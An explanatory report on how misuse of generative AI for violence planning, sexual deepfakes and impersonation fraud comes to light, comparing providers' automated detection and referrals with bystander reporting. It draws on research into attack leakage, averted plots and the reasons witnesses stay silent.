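# Bystander reporting as a way to detect misuse of generative AI

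## What is bystander reporting, and where does it fit in detecting AI misuse?

Bystander reporting is when someone who is not involved in a harmful act or plan learns about it and tells somebody who can step in. In February 2018, a grandmother in Everett, Washington, read her 18-year-old grandson's journal and found plans for a shooting at his high school. She also found a rifle in a guitar case. She called emergency services, and police arrested him that day. A judge later sentenced him to more than 22 years in prison. He had written the plans by hand in a journal he kept at home, where only family was likely to find it.

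Someone with the same plan today might work it out with a chatbot, which changes who can find out. The company that runs the chatbot can scan the conversation with software, but the grandmother may never learn of it unless he leaves the screen open or tells a friend. So for harm that involves generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request), it matters how much comes to light because a person spoke up and how much because software flagged it. It also matters why people who notice so often keep quiet, and what happens to the reports others make.

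In this report, a bystander is anyone outside the AI company who learns of misuse without taking part in it, such as a friend, parent, teacher, colleague or the intended victim. Victims aren't usually called bystanders, but the target of a fake image or scam call may be the only outsider with anything to report. Researchers who study planned attacks use the term "leakage" for when a person reveals, deliberately or not, an intent to do harm. Examples include boasting to a friend or leaving a journal where a relative can read it. A message to a chatbot also fits the definition, although a human may never read it.

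This report covers three kinds of misuse. In planning violence, a user asks a chatbot about weapons, targets or tactics, or talks a plan through with it. Sexual deepfakes are fabricated sexual images or videos of a real person. Fraud by impersonation uses a cloned voice or face, or text in someone else's style, to pass the fraudster off as a relative, a boss or an official. The signs a bystander can notice differ a good deal among the three. A bystander has to notice an intention to commit violence before anything has happened. A deepfake is itself evidence of misuse, and it tends to reach people who know the victim. The target of a scam may have only the length of a phone call to become suspicious. Criminals and governments also use AI for hacking and covert propaganda, but the people best placed to report those uses are mostly security staff and professional investigators, rather than friends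 or parents.

### How a provider detects misuse

A provider is the company that runs an AI service and can see its users' activity. Providers detect misuse mainly with software that scans this activity, and their staff usually review what it flags. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes this process in detail in *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026.

Detection begins with software that checks what users write or upload and how their accounts behave. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among its tools. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples. It scores a message or image for a category such as violence or harassment, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before answering, which helps with long conversations where no single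 message looks alarming. A blocklist is a cruder tool, a list of words, links or other items that the provider has decided in advance to stop or flag.

Hash matching lets a provider recognise a known image without holding a copy of it. A mathematical function turns the picture into a short string of characters, the hash, which serves as a fingerprint of the file. Child-protection organisations keep databases of the hashes of images that people have confirmed as child sexual abuse material, and the provider checks the hash of each new upload against these databases. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash summarises the picture's visual pattern, so it changes only slightly when someone crops or compresses the image, and the software can accept a near match.

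In its 2024 transparency report under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, OpenAI wrote that it checked all images and videos uploaded to its consumer services against such a database. It also ran them through classifiers from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to find material that hash matching misses because nobody has catalogued it yet, such as a deepfake a teenager has just made. When a classifier flagged a likely abuse image, OpenAI temporarily removed it and a human moderator reviewed it. If the moderator judged it illegal, the company reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. Providers are still adding to these tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool in November 2026.

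Trained staff then assess the flagged account or conversation. According to OpenAI, they look at the exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. For example, a novelist and a would-be attacker can type the same sentence. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case up for closer review. This process depends on having enough reviewers, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that faces millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

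If reviewers find a serious enough breach, OpenAI bans the user. It may close the account, close the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most enforcement ends there, and only the company and the user know about it.

A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation. Staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. This is a referral, meaning a provider's decision to pass a user's details to the police or another authority.

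Whether OpenAI refers a user to the police depends heavily on how staff interpret "imminent and credible". In a letter to Canada's AI minister in February 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, the means and the timing of an attack before staff can treat the risk as imminent. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned that account in June 2025 without telling the police. Looser criteria should catch more people who mean what they write, but they should also produce more false alarms, meaning flags or reports about someone who was not planning or doing harm.

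Referrals to law enforcement are no longer rare. OpenAI disclosed that it made over 200 from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026). It did not break that figure down by country or outcome, compare it with earlier quarters, or give the number of users or conversations behind it, so we can tell very little from it about how well referrals work. In one case OpenAI pointed to, the company passed information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and Brazilian police arrested a farmer on suspicion of planning to kill his young son. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty.

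When comparing automated detection with bystander reporting, a provider's human reviewers belong with the automated system. They generally learn of a user because software showed them the conversation. They do not know the user and cannot tell whether he has just lost his job or bought a gun unless he typed it. The same applies to the investigators OpenAI assigns to search its services for particular abuses, such as scams. They choose where to look, but they look at the provider's own data. If reviewers counted as bystanders, nearly every serious case that a classifier flagged would count as caught by a person, making the comparison uninformative.

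Each of these steps also requires the provider to see how the model is being used. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where no provider can scan or review prompts, ban an account or make a referral. Makers of such models can train them to refuse some requests, but a refusal on a private computer alerts no one. A social network or a bank may still catch the resulting image or payment with its own software, but only once it reaches that company's service. Before then, detection depends on people near the user, or on police already investigating for another reason.

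### What has to happen before a bystander's report works

A bystander has to learn of the plan, recognise it as serious and report it, and then whoever receives the report has to act. The report might go to the police, a school, an employer, the AI provider or a tip line, which is a phone, app or web service that passes reports of worrying behaviour to people who can act. Many schools and workplaces also use threat assessment, a structured process in which a team judges whether a person poses a risk of violence and decides how to respond.

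A failure at any one point is enough to lose the case, so the chances multiply. Suppose that in 80% of cases some bystander learns of the plan. In 60% of those cases the bystander takes it seriously, in half of what remains the bystander reports it, and in 70% of the reported cases the recipient acts. These numbers are invented for illustration. They give

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.17

or about one plan in six. Someone who knew only the first number would have guessed that bystanders could stop most attacks, which is why high leakage, such as studies of some kinds of past attack have found, does not by itself mean high detection.

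Each figure after the first applies only to the cases that got through the previous step. The 0.5 is the share of bystanders who report, among those who already know of a plan and believe it. A survey of whether the general public would report a threat doesn't measure this share, and using its figure in the calculation would probably make the result too high.

The arithmetic also shows roughly where improvement would help most. In this example, the total would rise from 0.17 to 0.34 if every bystander who took a plan seriously reported it, to 0.28 if bystanders recognized every plan they learned of as serious, to 0.24 if recipients followed up on every report, and to only 0.21 if every planner leaked. Different starting numbers would change this order, but the total can never be higher than the lowest of the four numbers.

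More than one person may know of the plan. In the example, a bystander who knows has a 0.3 chance of both taking it seriously and reporting it (0.6 × 0.5). If three such people decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66, and the overall figure rises to 0.37. But friends rarely decide independently, because they reassure each other that he is joking, or each assumes that another has already told a teacher. The gain from extra witnesses is therefore likely to be smaller, and in a tight group it could be close to zero.

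If people who would once have confided in a friend now confide in an AI chatbot, fewer bystanders will learn of their plans and providers will hold more of the evidence. Bystanders may also find warning signs harder to recognize, since a chat about explosives that a parent sees could be homework, fiction or idle curiosity. But providers can help stop a plan only if the person uses a monitored service, the software flags the conversation, reviewers judge it serious, the company refers it to the police, and the police find the person in time.

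### Four detection routes

Comparing people with systems requires a consistent way of sorting cases. A case's detection route is how it first came to light, and there are four possible routes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Detection route | What happened first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Through a system | Automated detection, including review by the provider's staff, turned up the misuse | A classifier flags a chat about attacking a workplace, and a reviewer escalates it |
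| Through a person | A bystander learned of the misuse and reported it | A sister sees the chat on a shared laptop and calls the police |
| Through both independently | A system and a bystander each turned it up, and neither prompted the other | The sister calls the police in the same week that the provider makes a referral |
| Only after the harm | Nobody flagged or reported it beforehand | Detectives find the chats on the attacker's phone |

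Some cases involve both people and software, and their classification depends on which raised the concern first. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative whom the company may alert if its software and reviewers detect cause for concern. A case that began this way would count as detection through a system, because the software flagged the conversation before the friend or relative was alerted. A case counts as detection through a person if it began when an outsider used the reporting buttons in ChatGPT or OpenAI's web form, or sent a notice, which is a report of illegal content made to a provider under the Digital Services Act. This is true even though the provider's staff handle the report.

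Police requests for user data are easy to confuse with referrals, but they go from the police to the provider. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. Authorities who make such a request already have some reason to ask, so it cannot be counted as the provider's detection without knowing what prompted the inquiry.

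The detection route records only who noticed the misuse first. A provider that flags and bans an account but tells nobody has detected the misuse without necessarily preventing harm. Deepfakes and scams are harder to categorize because the victim may discover the misuse only through the harm, so the report comes both from a person and after the fact. Other cases never come to light. A friend who talks someone out of an attack leaves no police file, and a private ban leaves no public record, so any collection of known cases will miss some successes of both people and systems.

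## How often does someone know about an attack in advance?

About half of the people who carry out mass shootings in the United States reveal something of their intent beforehand. Far fewer disclosures reach the police or anyone else who could act. Nearly all the averted school attacks on record were discovered because someone spoke up, but a plot that nobody reports is seldom recorded unless it ends in an attack.

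The studies behind these figures cover school plots, mass shootings and terrorism, mostly from before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They are still the best evidence on whether anyone learns of a plan in time, because investigators later established what many of the plotters had said and who had heard it.

### School plots that someone stopped

The US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center studies how people come to commit planned attacks. Its 2021 report, *Averting Targeted School Violence*, examines 67 plots against American schools between 2006 and 2018. In each case, a current or former student had planned to attack the school and someone had stopped the plan. The grandmother's call in Everett is the kind of case it covers.

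According to a U.S. Secret Service release (2021), in all 67 cases a bystander, often another student, noticed worrying behaviour and told someone who could help. K-12 Dive, a trade publication for educators, repeated this claim. But a table in the full study shows that the plotters identified themselves in three cases and that two more are unclear, which leaves 62 of 67 (93%) that clearly fit the description.

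The behaviour that worried people included open talk about the attack, other threats or violence, and an unusual interest in weapons. So a report did not always depend on leakage. A classmate who has heard nothing about an attack can still report a boy's fixation on guns, and whoever looks into it may then find the plan. Classmates were the most likely to know what a plotter had been saying, and the study recommended more training for students in how to report it.

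Some of the study's percentages are easy to misread because several students can plan an attack together. If ten pairs of students each plot an attack, and one student in each pair tells a friend, then only half the plotters have told anyone, but all ten plots have leaked. One percentage can be checked against a count in K-12 Dive, which reports that 21 schools, or 31%, had staff with experience in assessing students' behaviour, such as counsellors and psychologists. Since 21 is 31% of 67, that figure is a percentage of plots, with one school for each, rather than of students.

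### Attackers who gave warning

Researchers can trace what happened before a completed attack whether or not anyone had reported the attacker. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers 170 people who had each killed at least four others in a public place, in attacks going back to 1966. Nearly half had communicated an intent to do harm. Of those, 44.3% had disclosed specific plans for a mass shooting, or about a fifth of all 170. The others who communicated intent had given people less information to report.

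Leakage was more common among attackers who had received counselling or had been suicidal, and Peterson and colleagues suggest that it is best understood as a cry for help. If so, the person who hears it may be able to help even without knowing whether the threat is real. But part of the link with counselling could arise because therapists keep notes, which makes a patient's remarks to a therapist more likely to end up in the record than his remarks to a friend.

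The FBI found a slightly higher rate among 63 of the active shooters who attacked between 2000 and 2013. *Portrait of a Shooter*, a summary from ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 56% leaked violent intentions. People had also noticed problems in how 57% of the shooters dealt with others, and signs of trouble with mental health in 62%. This group differs from the one that Peterson and colleagues studied, because an active shooter need not have killed four people, or anyone.

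*Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026), the largest recent study, has a much higher headline figure. It found that 150 of 175 perpetrators, or 85.7%, had leaked. But of the 370 mass public shootings the researchers identified from 1999 to 2024, they kept only the 171 in which they could find warning behaviours and communications, so a high rate of leakage is not surprising. Dividing the 150 leakers by all 378 perpetrators gives 40%, which is a minimum because some of the 203 perpetrators left out may have told someone who never came forward. Stateline's *Most mass shooters show warning signs before attacks, study finds* reported the 86% without mentioning how the researchers had chosen the cases, and a reader would naturally take it as the rate for mass shooters in general.

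The researchers found warning signs for 42 of the 61 shootings at schools (69%), but for only 43 of the 101 at workplaces (43%). This may be because students talk more than employees do, or because investigators examine school shootings more thoroughly and leave more records, but the figures can't show which.

Most of the leakage in the 2026 study happened in ordinary conversation. Of the 175 perpetrators, 121 had told someone aloud or by text message, 55 had posted something online for a general audience, and 29 had written online to a particular person. Schildkraut and colleagues identified who had noticed the leakage for 134 of them. Most often it was friends they knew in person (37 perpetrators), parents or guardians (35) or coworkers (33). Mental-health professionals or people in similar roles had noticed it for 18 perpetrators, and strangers for 18.

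On average, leakage reached just over two of these categories of people, and in 40% of the cases with known observers it reached only one. A category can include any number of people, so "friends" might mean one friend or many. Still, this pattern is a reason to doubt that a single bystander will see the danger clearly. A coworker may have heard the grievance and a brother may know about the new rifle, but they have little reason to tell each other what they know.

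The warnings also varied in clarity. About 43% of the perpetrators had made a direct threat, one that names an act and a target, and 29% had made a veiled threat (the researchers' example is "People like you won't be around much longer"). Many people who talk that way never hurt anyone, and none of these studies counts them. A leakage rate is the share of attackers who gave a warning, not the share of people giving such warnings who go on to attack.

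Planning often lasted long enough for someone to act. It averaged about ten months among the 63 perpetrators whose planning the researchers could date, although a few very long cases raise the average and some perpetrators planned and attacked on the same day. The planning also left traces that friends don't usually see. Forty-five perpetrators had researched the location, 44 had studied earlier mass shooters and 30 had looked into weapons. A chatbot provider might see this kind of research if a user did it through the chatbot.

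### How often the people who knew made a report

Observers reported leakage by 66 of the study's 175 perpetrators (38%), or 44% of the 150 who leaked. They reported 45 perpetrators to the police and 25 to a supervisor or administrator, with some overlap. There is no known report about the other 84 leakers, and the next section discusses why.

The study contains only one report to an anonymous tip line. This is weak evidence against tip lines, since an attack that a tip prevented would not appear in a collection of completed attacks. The 66 reports are better evidence about what happens after a report, because in each case someone did what safety campaigns ask and the attack still took place. Some of the reports may have gone to a person with no power to intervene, or been too vague to justify an arrest. But more than two-thirds of them reached the police at least once, so a good part of the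 problem arose after the report.

### Terrorist plots

Terrorism is a useful contrast because agencies already look for it with informants, wiretaps and undercover officers. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covers 86 plots against US targets from 1999 to 2009 in which the plotters meant to kill people or wreck critical infrastructure. The authorities foiled 68 and the other 18 went ahead. The first clue came from members of the public in 20 of the foiled plots (29%), from federal law enforcement in another 20, from state or local police in 15 and from intelligence agencies in 13.

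In 12 of the foiled plots, the first clue was an unprompted tip from someone who knew about that particular plot. In another 12, the plotter tried to recruit an undercover agent or an informant. Strom and colleagues credit public tips and informants together with about 40% of foiled plots. But informants already work with the police, so the 29% is the better figure for comparing bystanders with surveillance.

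Strangers who noticed something odd contributed little. Only one plot was discovered through a report of possible surveillance of a target, such as a man photographing a building, although official guidance at the time emphasised such behaviour. Most of the useful reports came from people who knew something definite. Dahl's study of failed attacks, *The Plots that Failed* (2011), similarly found that agencies usually disrupt plots by getting precise information about specific plans, often through ground-level domestic work, and seldom by linking scattered fragments of information.

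Automated methods also played a small part in uncovering the plots that Strom and colleagues collected. Internet monitoring supplied the first clue in three plots, and in three a link to another investigation or to intelligence records prompted a full investigation. The researchers relied on public sources and warn that these probably understate what intelligence agencies achieve in secret. The data also end in 2009, so they are a poor guide to what a provider's software could catch now.

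Seven of the 18 attacks that went ahead were preceded by a clue that might have stopped them. In two of the seven, a member of the public came forward. A year before the Columbine High School shooting in 1999, police prepared an affidavit for a search warrant after a complaint that one of the future attackers was boasting online about building bombs, but they never carried out the search. In 2009, the father of the man who would try to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day told US officials about his son's extremist views and recent disappearance. Officials opened a file but left the son out of the main screening database because they had too little specific information.

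Nearly 30% of plots by single individuals reached execution, compared with 16% of plots by groups. Someone who acts alone doesn't have to recruit anybody, so there may be fewer people who could give the plot away. It is also easier to place an informant in a group than near someone acting alone, and these figures don't show which explanation matters more.

In a later project funded by the US Justice Department, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, gathered more than 600 mass attack plots, some with personal motives and others with ideological ones. According to the Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks*, public reporting prevented almost two-thirds of the foiled plots. That is more than double the share in *Building on Clues*, probably in large part because the mix of cases was different. Intelligence agencies don't watch most angry students or sacked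 employees, so if anyone discovers their plans in advance, it will usually be someone they know.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | Cases | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 mass public shooters, back to 1966 | Communicating an intent to do harm | Nearly half |
| FBI, as summarised by ASIS | 63 active shooters, 2000–2013 | Leaking violent intentions | 56% |
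| Schildkraut and colleagues | 175 mass public shooters with known warning signs, 1999–2024 | Communicating thoughts, intentions or plans to a third party, including by online posts and artwork | 86% (at least 40% of all 378 shooters) |
| U.S. Secret Service | 67 averted school plots, 2006–2018 | A bystander noticing concerning behaviour and reporting it | 93% to 100% |
| Strom and colleagues | 68 foiled terrorist plots, 1999–2009 | A member of the public supplying the first clue | 29% |
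| Office of Justice Programs | Foiled plots among more than 600 mass attack plots | Public reporting preventing the attack | Almost two-thirds |

The first three rows measure leakage and the last three measure reporting, so the two sets of figures in the last column aren't comparable. The biggest gap among the first three comes from the choice of cases. Once the 86% is converted to a minimum of 40% for all shooters, all three studies are consistent with a true rate of around half.

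The rate also depends on how a study defines leakage. A study that counts "thoughts" as well as plans, and drawings as well as statements, will find more leakers than one that requires an expressed intent to harm. Under the narrowest definition in these studies, a specific plan for a mass shooting, the rate falls to about a fifth. This narrow definition may be more relevant to bystander reporting, since it is easier to report a specific plan to the police than a dark remark.

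The rate also depends on how thoroughly researchers searched. Schildkraut and colleagues filed more than 280 public records requests and collected over 154,000 pages, most of them from police and courts. Leakage that nobody wrote down is counted as no leakage, so incomplete records lower the rate, and records of attacks from the 1960s and 1970s are likely to be less complete. Hindsight raises the rate, because acquaintances search their memories for signs after a shooting, and a remark that meant nothing at the time can end up in a police statement as a warning.

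### What averted plots can't tell us

The Secret Service's 93% is the share of known averted plots in which a bystander's report clearly played a part. Calculating the share of all school plots that bystanders catch would require knowing about the plots nobody caught. Completed attacks almost always become public, but a plot that someone stopped becomes public only if it led to an arrest or some other record, and one that the plotter quietly gave up may never be known to anyone else.

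START (2017), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, distinguishes between successful, foiled and failed plots. In a successful plot, the plotters carry out the action they intended. In a foiled plot, relatives, the public or the authorities intervene to stop it. A failed plot ends because the plotters make a technical mistake or change their minds. Studies of averted school attacks cover foiled plots but miss nearly all of those that plotters abandoned after changing their minds.

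Leaving aside the abandoned plots, the missing calculation is simple. If A is the true number of averted plots and C the number of completed ones, and bystanders are behind 93% of the averted plots, then

share of plots that bystanders catch = 0.93 × A ÷ (A + C)

With equal numbers of averted and completed plots, the answer is 47%. With three averted plots for every completed one, it rises to 70%, and with three completed for every averted one, it drops to 23%. The 93% is the same in each case, so the answer depends on a ratio that the study was not designed to measure. Comparing the 67 averted plots with the 61 school shootings that Schildkraut and colleagues counted would not give a reliable ratio, because the periods and definitions differ and nobody knows how many other plots a school or family dealt with privately.

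*Building on Clues* includes both foiled and executed plots, so its data can be used to calculate how often the public supplied the first clue. This happened in 20 of 86 plots, or 23%. But the result depends heavily on which cases are included. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. They had sensible reasons, since such attacks got little press coverage and were a low priority for investigators. Adding 135 of them would lower the public's share to about 9%, and the share of all plots that the authorities foiled from 79% to 31%.

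Some foiled plots would also never have become attacks, because the plotters would have lost their nerve. The plotters who talk freely may be the least committed. If someone would have lost interest anyway, the plot is counted as an averted attack when a friend reports it and is not counted at all otherwise. More reporting therefore leads researchers to find more of these plots, even if the number of attacks stays the same. This complicates any claim of progress. *Terrorist Plots Against the United States* (Strom, Hollywood and Pope, 2016), for example, found that the country thwarted plots more successfully after the September 11 attacks than in the six years before. Closer surveillance would stop more attacks, but it would also uncover more plots that would never have been carried out.

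Comparing averted with completed attacks helps with some of this. If plotters in both groups told friends equally often, telling a friend would not explain the difference in outcome, and researchers should look at what the friends did. A comparison can also show whether averted plots involved more people or longer preparation. Researchers need to collect both groups in the same way, which the RAND project tried to do. According to the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, the team collected foiled and completed plots together, using official and previously unreleased records as well as press reports. This should bring in foiled plots that never made the news, but not those that no official heard about.

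The comparison is much less useful for judging reporting. Someone made a report in 93% or more of the averted cases, compared with 44% of the cases where the attacker leaked the plan and went on to attack. But plots usually enter the averted group because someone reported them, so a large gap would appear even if many of the reported plotters would never have acted. Among leaked plots that end in either an attack or an intervention, the share that someone reports probably lies roughly between the two figures. Including abandoned plots, which hardly anyone reports, would lower that share.

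## Why do people who know often say nothing?

Some people who know about a planned attack keep quiet because they think the planner is joking, and others because they expect a report to do more harm than good. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and from surveys about hypothetical cases. It shows fairly well what the reasons are, but not how much each one matters.

### The Bystander Study

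A US government review of 37 school attacks from 1974 to 2000 found that at least one other person knew something about the plan in 81% of them. Pollack, Modzeleski and Rooney (2008) later tried to find out why the attacks had gone ahead anyway in *Prior Knowledge of Potential School-Based Violence*, which researchers often call the Bystander Study. The Secret Service and the Department of Education published it.

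The researchers identified 198 bystanders in the files on the 37 attacks, and looked separately for students who had known about attacks that were averted. They contacted 29 suitable people, but 14 refused or never completed the consent process. Of the 15 they interviewed, nine had attended schools where a shooting took place and six had attended schools where one was averted.

The files suggest that most bystanders had direct information and some time to use it. The attacker had told 82% of them personally. Among the 91 with recorded timing, 59% found out days or weeks ahead, 22% found out months or years ahead, and 19% had a few hours or less. Only 4% of those who knew tried to talk the attacker out of it.

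The interviewees who came forward tended to mention a good relationship with an adult at school, or a feeling that staff would take them seriously. One spoke to other adults after her parents reassured her that it was the right thing to do. Another interviewee consulted a parent figure, who advised him to "mind his own business". He kept the information to himself, and a shooting took place at his school the next day.

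These accounts are hard to generalise from because the interviewees came from only eight incidents, some were adults recalling their school days, and all of them knew how the incident had ended. The researchers had expected two distinct groups, but merged the six with the nine because their answers overlapped so much. The study can therefore list reasons for silence, but it can't show which of them distinguish people who report from people who don't. It is also smaller than some later accounts suggest. *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases* (Fiedler, Sommer and colleagues, 2020) describes it as interviews with 119 students, but 119 is the number of bystanders whose relationship to the attacker was described in the files.

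### Not believing the threat

Several of the people Pollack and colleagues interviewed had heard about a planned attack but did not believe it. One attacker "kept eating his pizza while discussing the event", and another would say something violent and then laugh. Other plans sounded too extreme to be real. Some attackers had made threats for so long, or so openly in front of teachers, that students assumed the threats were empty. Bystanders also tended to think they had more time than they did. How specific their information was did not determine how likely they thought the attack was or how soon they expected it.

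Fiedler and colleagues found much the same in police files on 11 school attacks in Germany. In every case, at least one fellow student knew something, but students told an adult in only five. Students and teachers usually first looked for an ordinary explanation, such as anger after an argument or teenage moodiness. If they found one, they generally took the behaviour to be harmless and told nobody. They considered how serious it was only if they had no such explanation, and even then they might decide that the person had no weapon or wasn't capable of an attack.

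German students mostly found a threat more alarming when they heard it repeatedly, but some of the American students had stopped taking threats seriously because they heard them so often. In both countries, bystanders gave their explanations after the event, and it is easier to tell a police officer that you thought a friend was joking than that you believed him and did nothing. Disbelief may therefore be somewhat less common than these accounts make it seem.

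### Assuming that someone else will act

In the 1960s, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested whether people are slower to help when others could do it instead. In their best-known experiment, published in 1968, a student alone in a room talked with other students over an intercom and heard one of them apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought there was one other listener, and to 31% among those who thought there were four. The psychologists called this diffusion of responsibility.

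For the victim, what matters is whether anyone goes for help. If real listeners had each acted independently at these rates, the chance of at least one doing so would be

- 85% with one listener
- 1 − 0.38² = 86% with two listeners
- 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% with five listeners

So the extra listeners would have made almost no difference. If friends who knew of a plan to attack a school behaved the same way, the authorities would be about as likely to hear of it when one friend knew as when five did.

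In another of their experiments, smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two others in the room, secretly working with the experimenters, ignored it. People seem to have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A student whose friends all laugh at a threat may likewise assume it isn't serious.

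These experiments involved strangers and emergencies that lasted minutes, while friends may know about a plan for weeks. In a closer example from the Bystander Study, two students at the same school had heard a boy make violent threats in front of teachers. Both assumed staff were dealing with him, and one thought they "had everything under control". The school had disciplined the boy for having a gun on school property but hadn't told the students. One of them later wished it had, because someone who knew about both the gun and the threats might have acted before the shooting.

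### Loyalty and fear

Teenagers often follow an unwritten rule against telling adults about one another. In *Code of Silence*, Syvertsen, Flanagan and Stout (2009) asked 1,933 students at 13 schools what they would do if a peer planned to "do something dangerous" at school. Acting on their own was more popular than telling a teacher or principal, discussing it only with a friend, or doing nothing. High school students were less willing than middle school students to confront the peer or tell staff.

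Students who thought well of their school were more likely to act. Their expectations about whether telling a teacher would have bad consequences explained this link, so what looks like loyalty may partly be a judgement about how adults will respond.

Students may also follow a code of silence that few of their classmates support. *Misperceiving A Code of Silence* covers 12,903 students at 30 US schools. In most of those schools, the majority personally thought that students should tell the authorities about a weapon. The researchers also asked students what they believed their peers thought, since a student who approves of telling may keep quiet if he expects his friends to disapprove. But it is easier to approve of telling in a survey than to do it. For *Averting School Rampage Student Intervention Amid a Persistent Code of Silence*, Madfis interviewed staff and police who had helped stop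 planned attacks at 11 schools, and concluded that researchers and educators overestimate how far students have broken the code.

Adults describe a similar conflict. For *Community Reporting Thresholds* (2022), Eisenman, Weine and colleagues read 123 people in California and Illinois a story about a man who seemed to be planning an attack, and asked them to respond as someone close to him. People said that being closer to him would make them more reluctant to go to the authorities and more likely to try to help him themselves. Yet care for him was also their main motive for reporting. Whether a caring relative reports may therefore depend on what she thinks will happen to him.

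Many participants feared that the potential attacker would find out who had reported him and take revenge on them or their families. A few thought a report might provoke him into attacking sooner. Others worried that the police would suspect them too, or ask why they hadn't come forward earlier. Students can fear the same from teachers. One student in the Bystander Study who knew about a weapon at school was reluctant to speak up because "you get in trouble or interrogated by teachers."

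Participants also feared what the police would do to the man. Some thought a report could ruin his life if he hadn't meant what he said, and others thought officers might shoot him during a mental-health crisis. White participants also raised the danger of police overreaction, though less often than others. The researchers report that all but one participant would involve the police if the situation became serious enough, but they quote two people who appear to rule out doing so, both because of concerns about immigration status.

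### Not trusting the recipient, or not knowing where to report

Students are more willing to report when they trust the adults at their school. Fiedler and colleagues cite an analysis of 7,318 students at 291 Virginia schools, in which those who felt supported by teachers were more willing to seek an adult's help with a threat of violence. This is only a correlation, and confident students may get on better with teachers and also find it easier to talk to them. *The Code of Silence in Schools*, which combines surveys of students and staff with administrative data, found that students' own characteristics and attitudes mattered most, although the school also made a difference. Improving a school's climate may therefore increase reporting less than the Virginia figures suggest.

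Students may also trust their families more than their schools. Campus Safety's *New Study Examines Likelihood of Students Reporting a Weapon on Campus* describes a survey in which most students said they would report a weapon, but were most likely to tell a parent or other relative and least likely to tell a principal or counsellor. The school may then hear about it only if the parent passes the report on, and one boy's parent figure told him to mind his own business. Principals may not realise how much they miss. In RAND's *Building More Trust in School Threat Reporting*, 64% of principals were very confident that threats would be reported, and only 1% were not confident.

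Eisenman and colleagues asked adults to rate how comfortable they would be sharing their concerns with different people, from 1 for most comfortable to 10 for least. Participants were most comfortable with mental-health professionals (2.9 on average), followed by friends (3.8) and relatives (4.1). Ratings for the police and FBI averaged around 5. White participants were more comfortable with the police than others were (3.6 against 4.6), but part of that gap may come from the stories they heard, because only white participants could choose the one about a white supremacist, which people found more serious.

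Others would be willing to report but don't know how. In ASIS International's *Creating an Upstander Culture*, the former FBI agent Katherine Schweit says two big impediments are not knowing whom to tell and not knowing what to report. Many of the people Eisenman and colleagues interviewed were unsure whether to call the emergency number, or whether there was anyone to contact besides the police. Some doubted that officers would accept a report about a plan before anyone had committed a crime.

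### Students, relatives and colleagues

The American interviews followed two earlier projects on community reporting thresholds, the points at which people decide to share a concern with the authorities. Michele Grossman studied Muslim Australians in 2015, and in 2017 Paul Thomas and colleagues, including Grossman, interviewed Muslim and white people in Britain. According to CREST, a UK security research centre that published the British findings, most people would go to the police only after trying to dissuade the person and then taking advice from relatives, friends and trusted community figures. They wanted to speak to a local officer face to face so that they could judge how seriously the officer took them.

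A later study of 97 people in three Canadian cities, summarised in CNA's *Empowering Bystanders to Report Concerns About Violent Extremism* (2026), found a similar pattern. Most participants described clear triggers for going to the police, usually a specific plan or signs of imminent violence. They generally preferred confidentiality to full anonymity, because it would protect them while still letting someone contact them afterwards. Most also wanted to know whether they had done the right thing.

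The agreement across four countries is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Grossman, Thomas or both worked on all four studies, which used similar imaginary scenarios. These scenarios also remove much of the first barrier, recognizing that something is wrong. A participant who hears a story about a possible attacker already knows this, while a real friend has to work it out from, say, a remark over lunch. This may be why adults in the interviews said a specific plan would prompt them to report, although specific details made little difference to how real bystanders in the Bystander Study judged the danger.

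Students and relatives tend to try something informal before telling anyone in authority. In these studies, students more often said they kept quiet because they hadn't believed the threat or because adults already knew, while relatives talked more about the damage a report could do. The difference may come partly from the methods, since most of the students were recalling real events and the relatives were imagining them. Relatives' caution also takes time. Someone who learns of a plan weeks ahead may have time to consult three people before calling the police, but 19% of the bystanders in the American school files had a few hours at most.

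There is less evidence about colleagues. One story in the American study was about Sam, an aggrieved employee researching mass shootings at his workplace. Participants responded to him much as they did to the extremists in the other stories, and some said they would ask human resources for advice. But they were members of the public imagining a situation, and they did not have to decide whether to report someone they would see at work the next day. Their answers are weaker evidence of how people behave at work than of how little they care about the motive for an attack.

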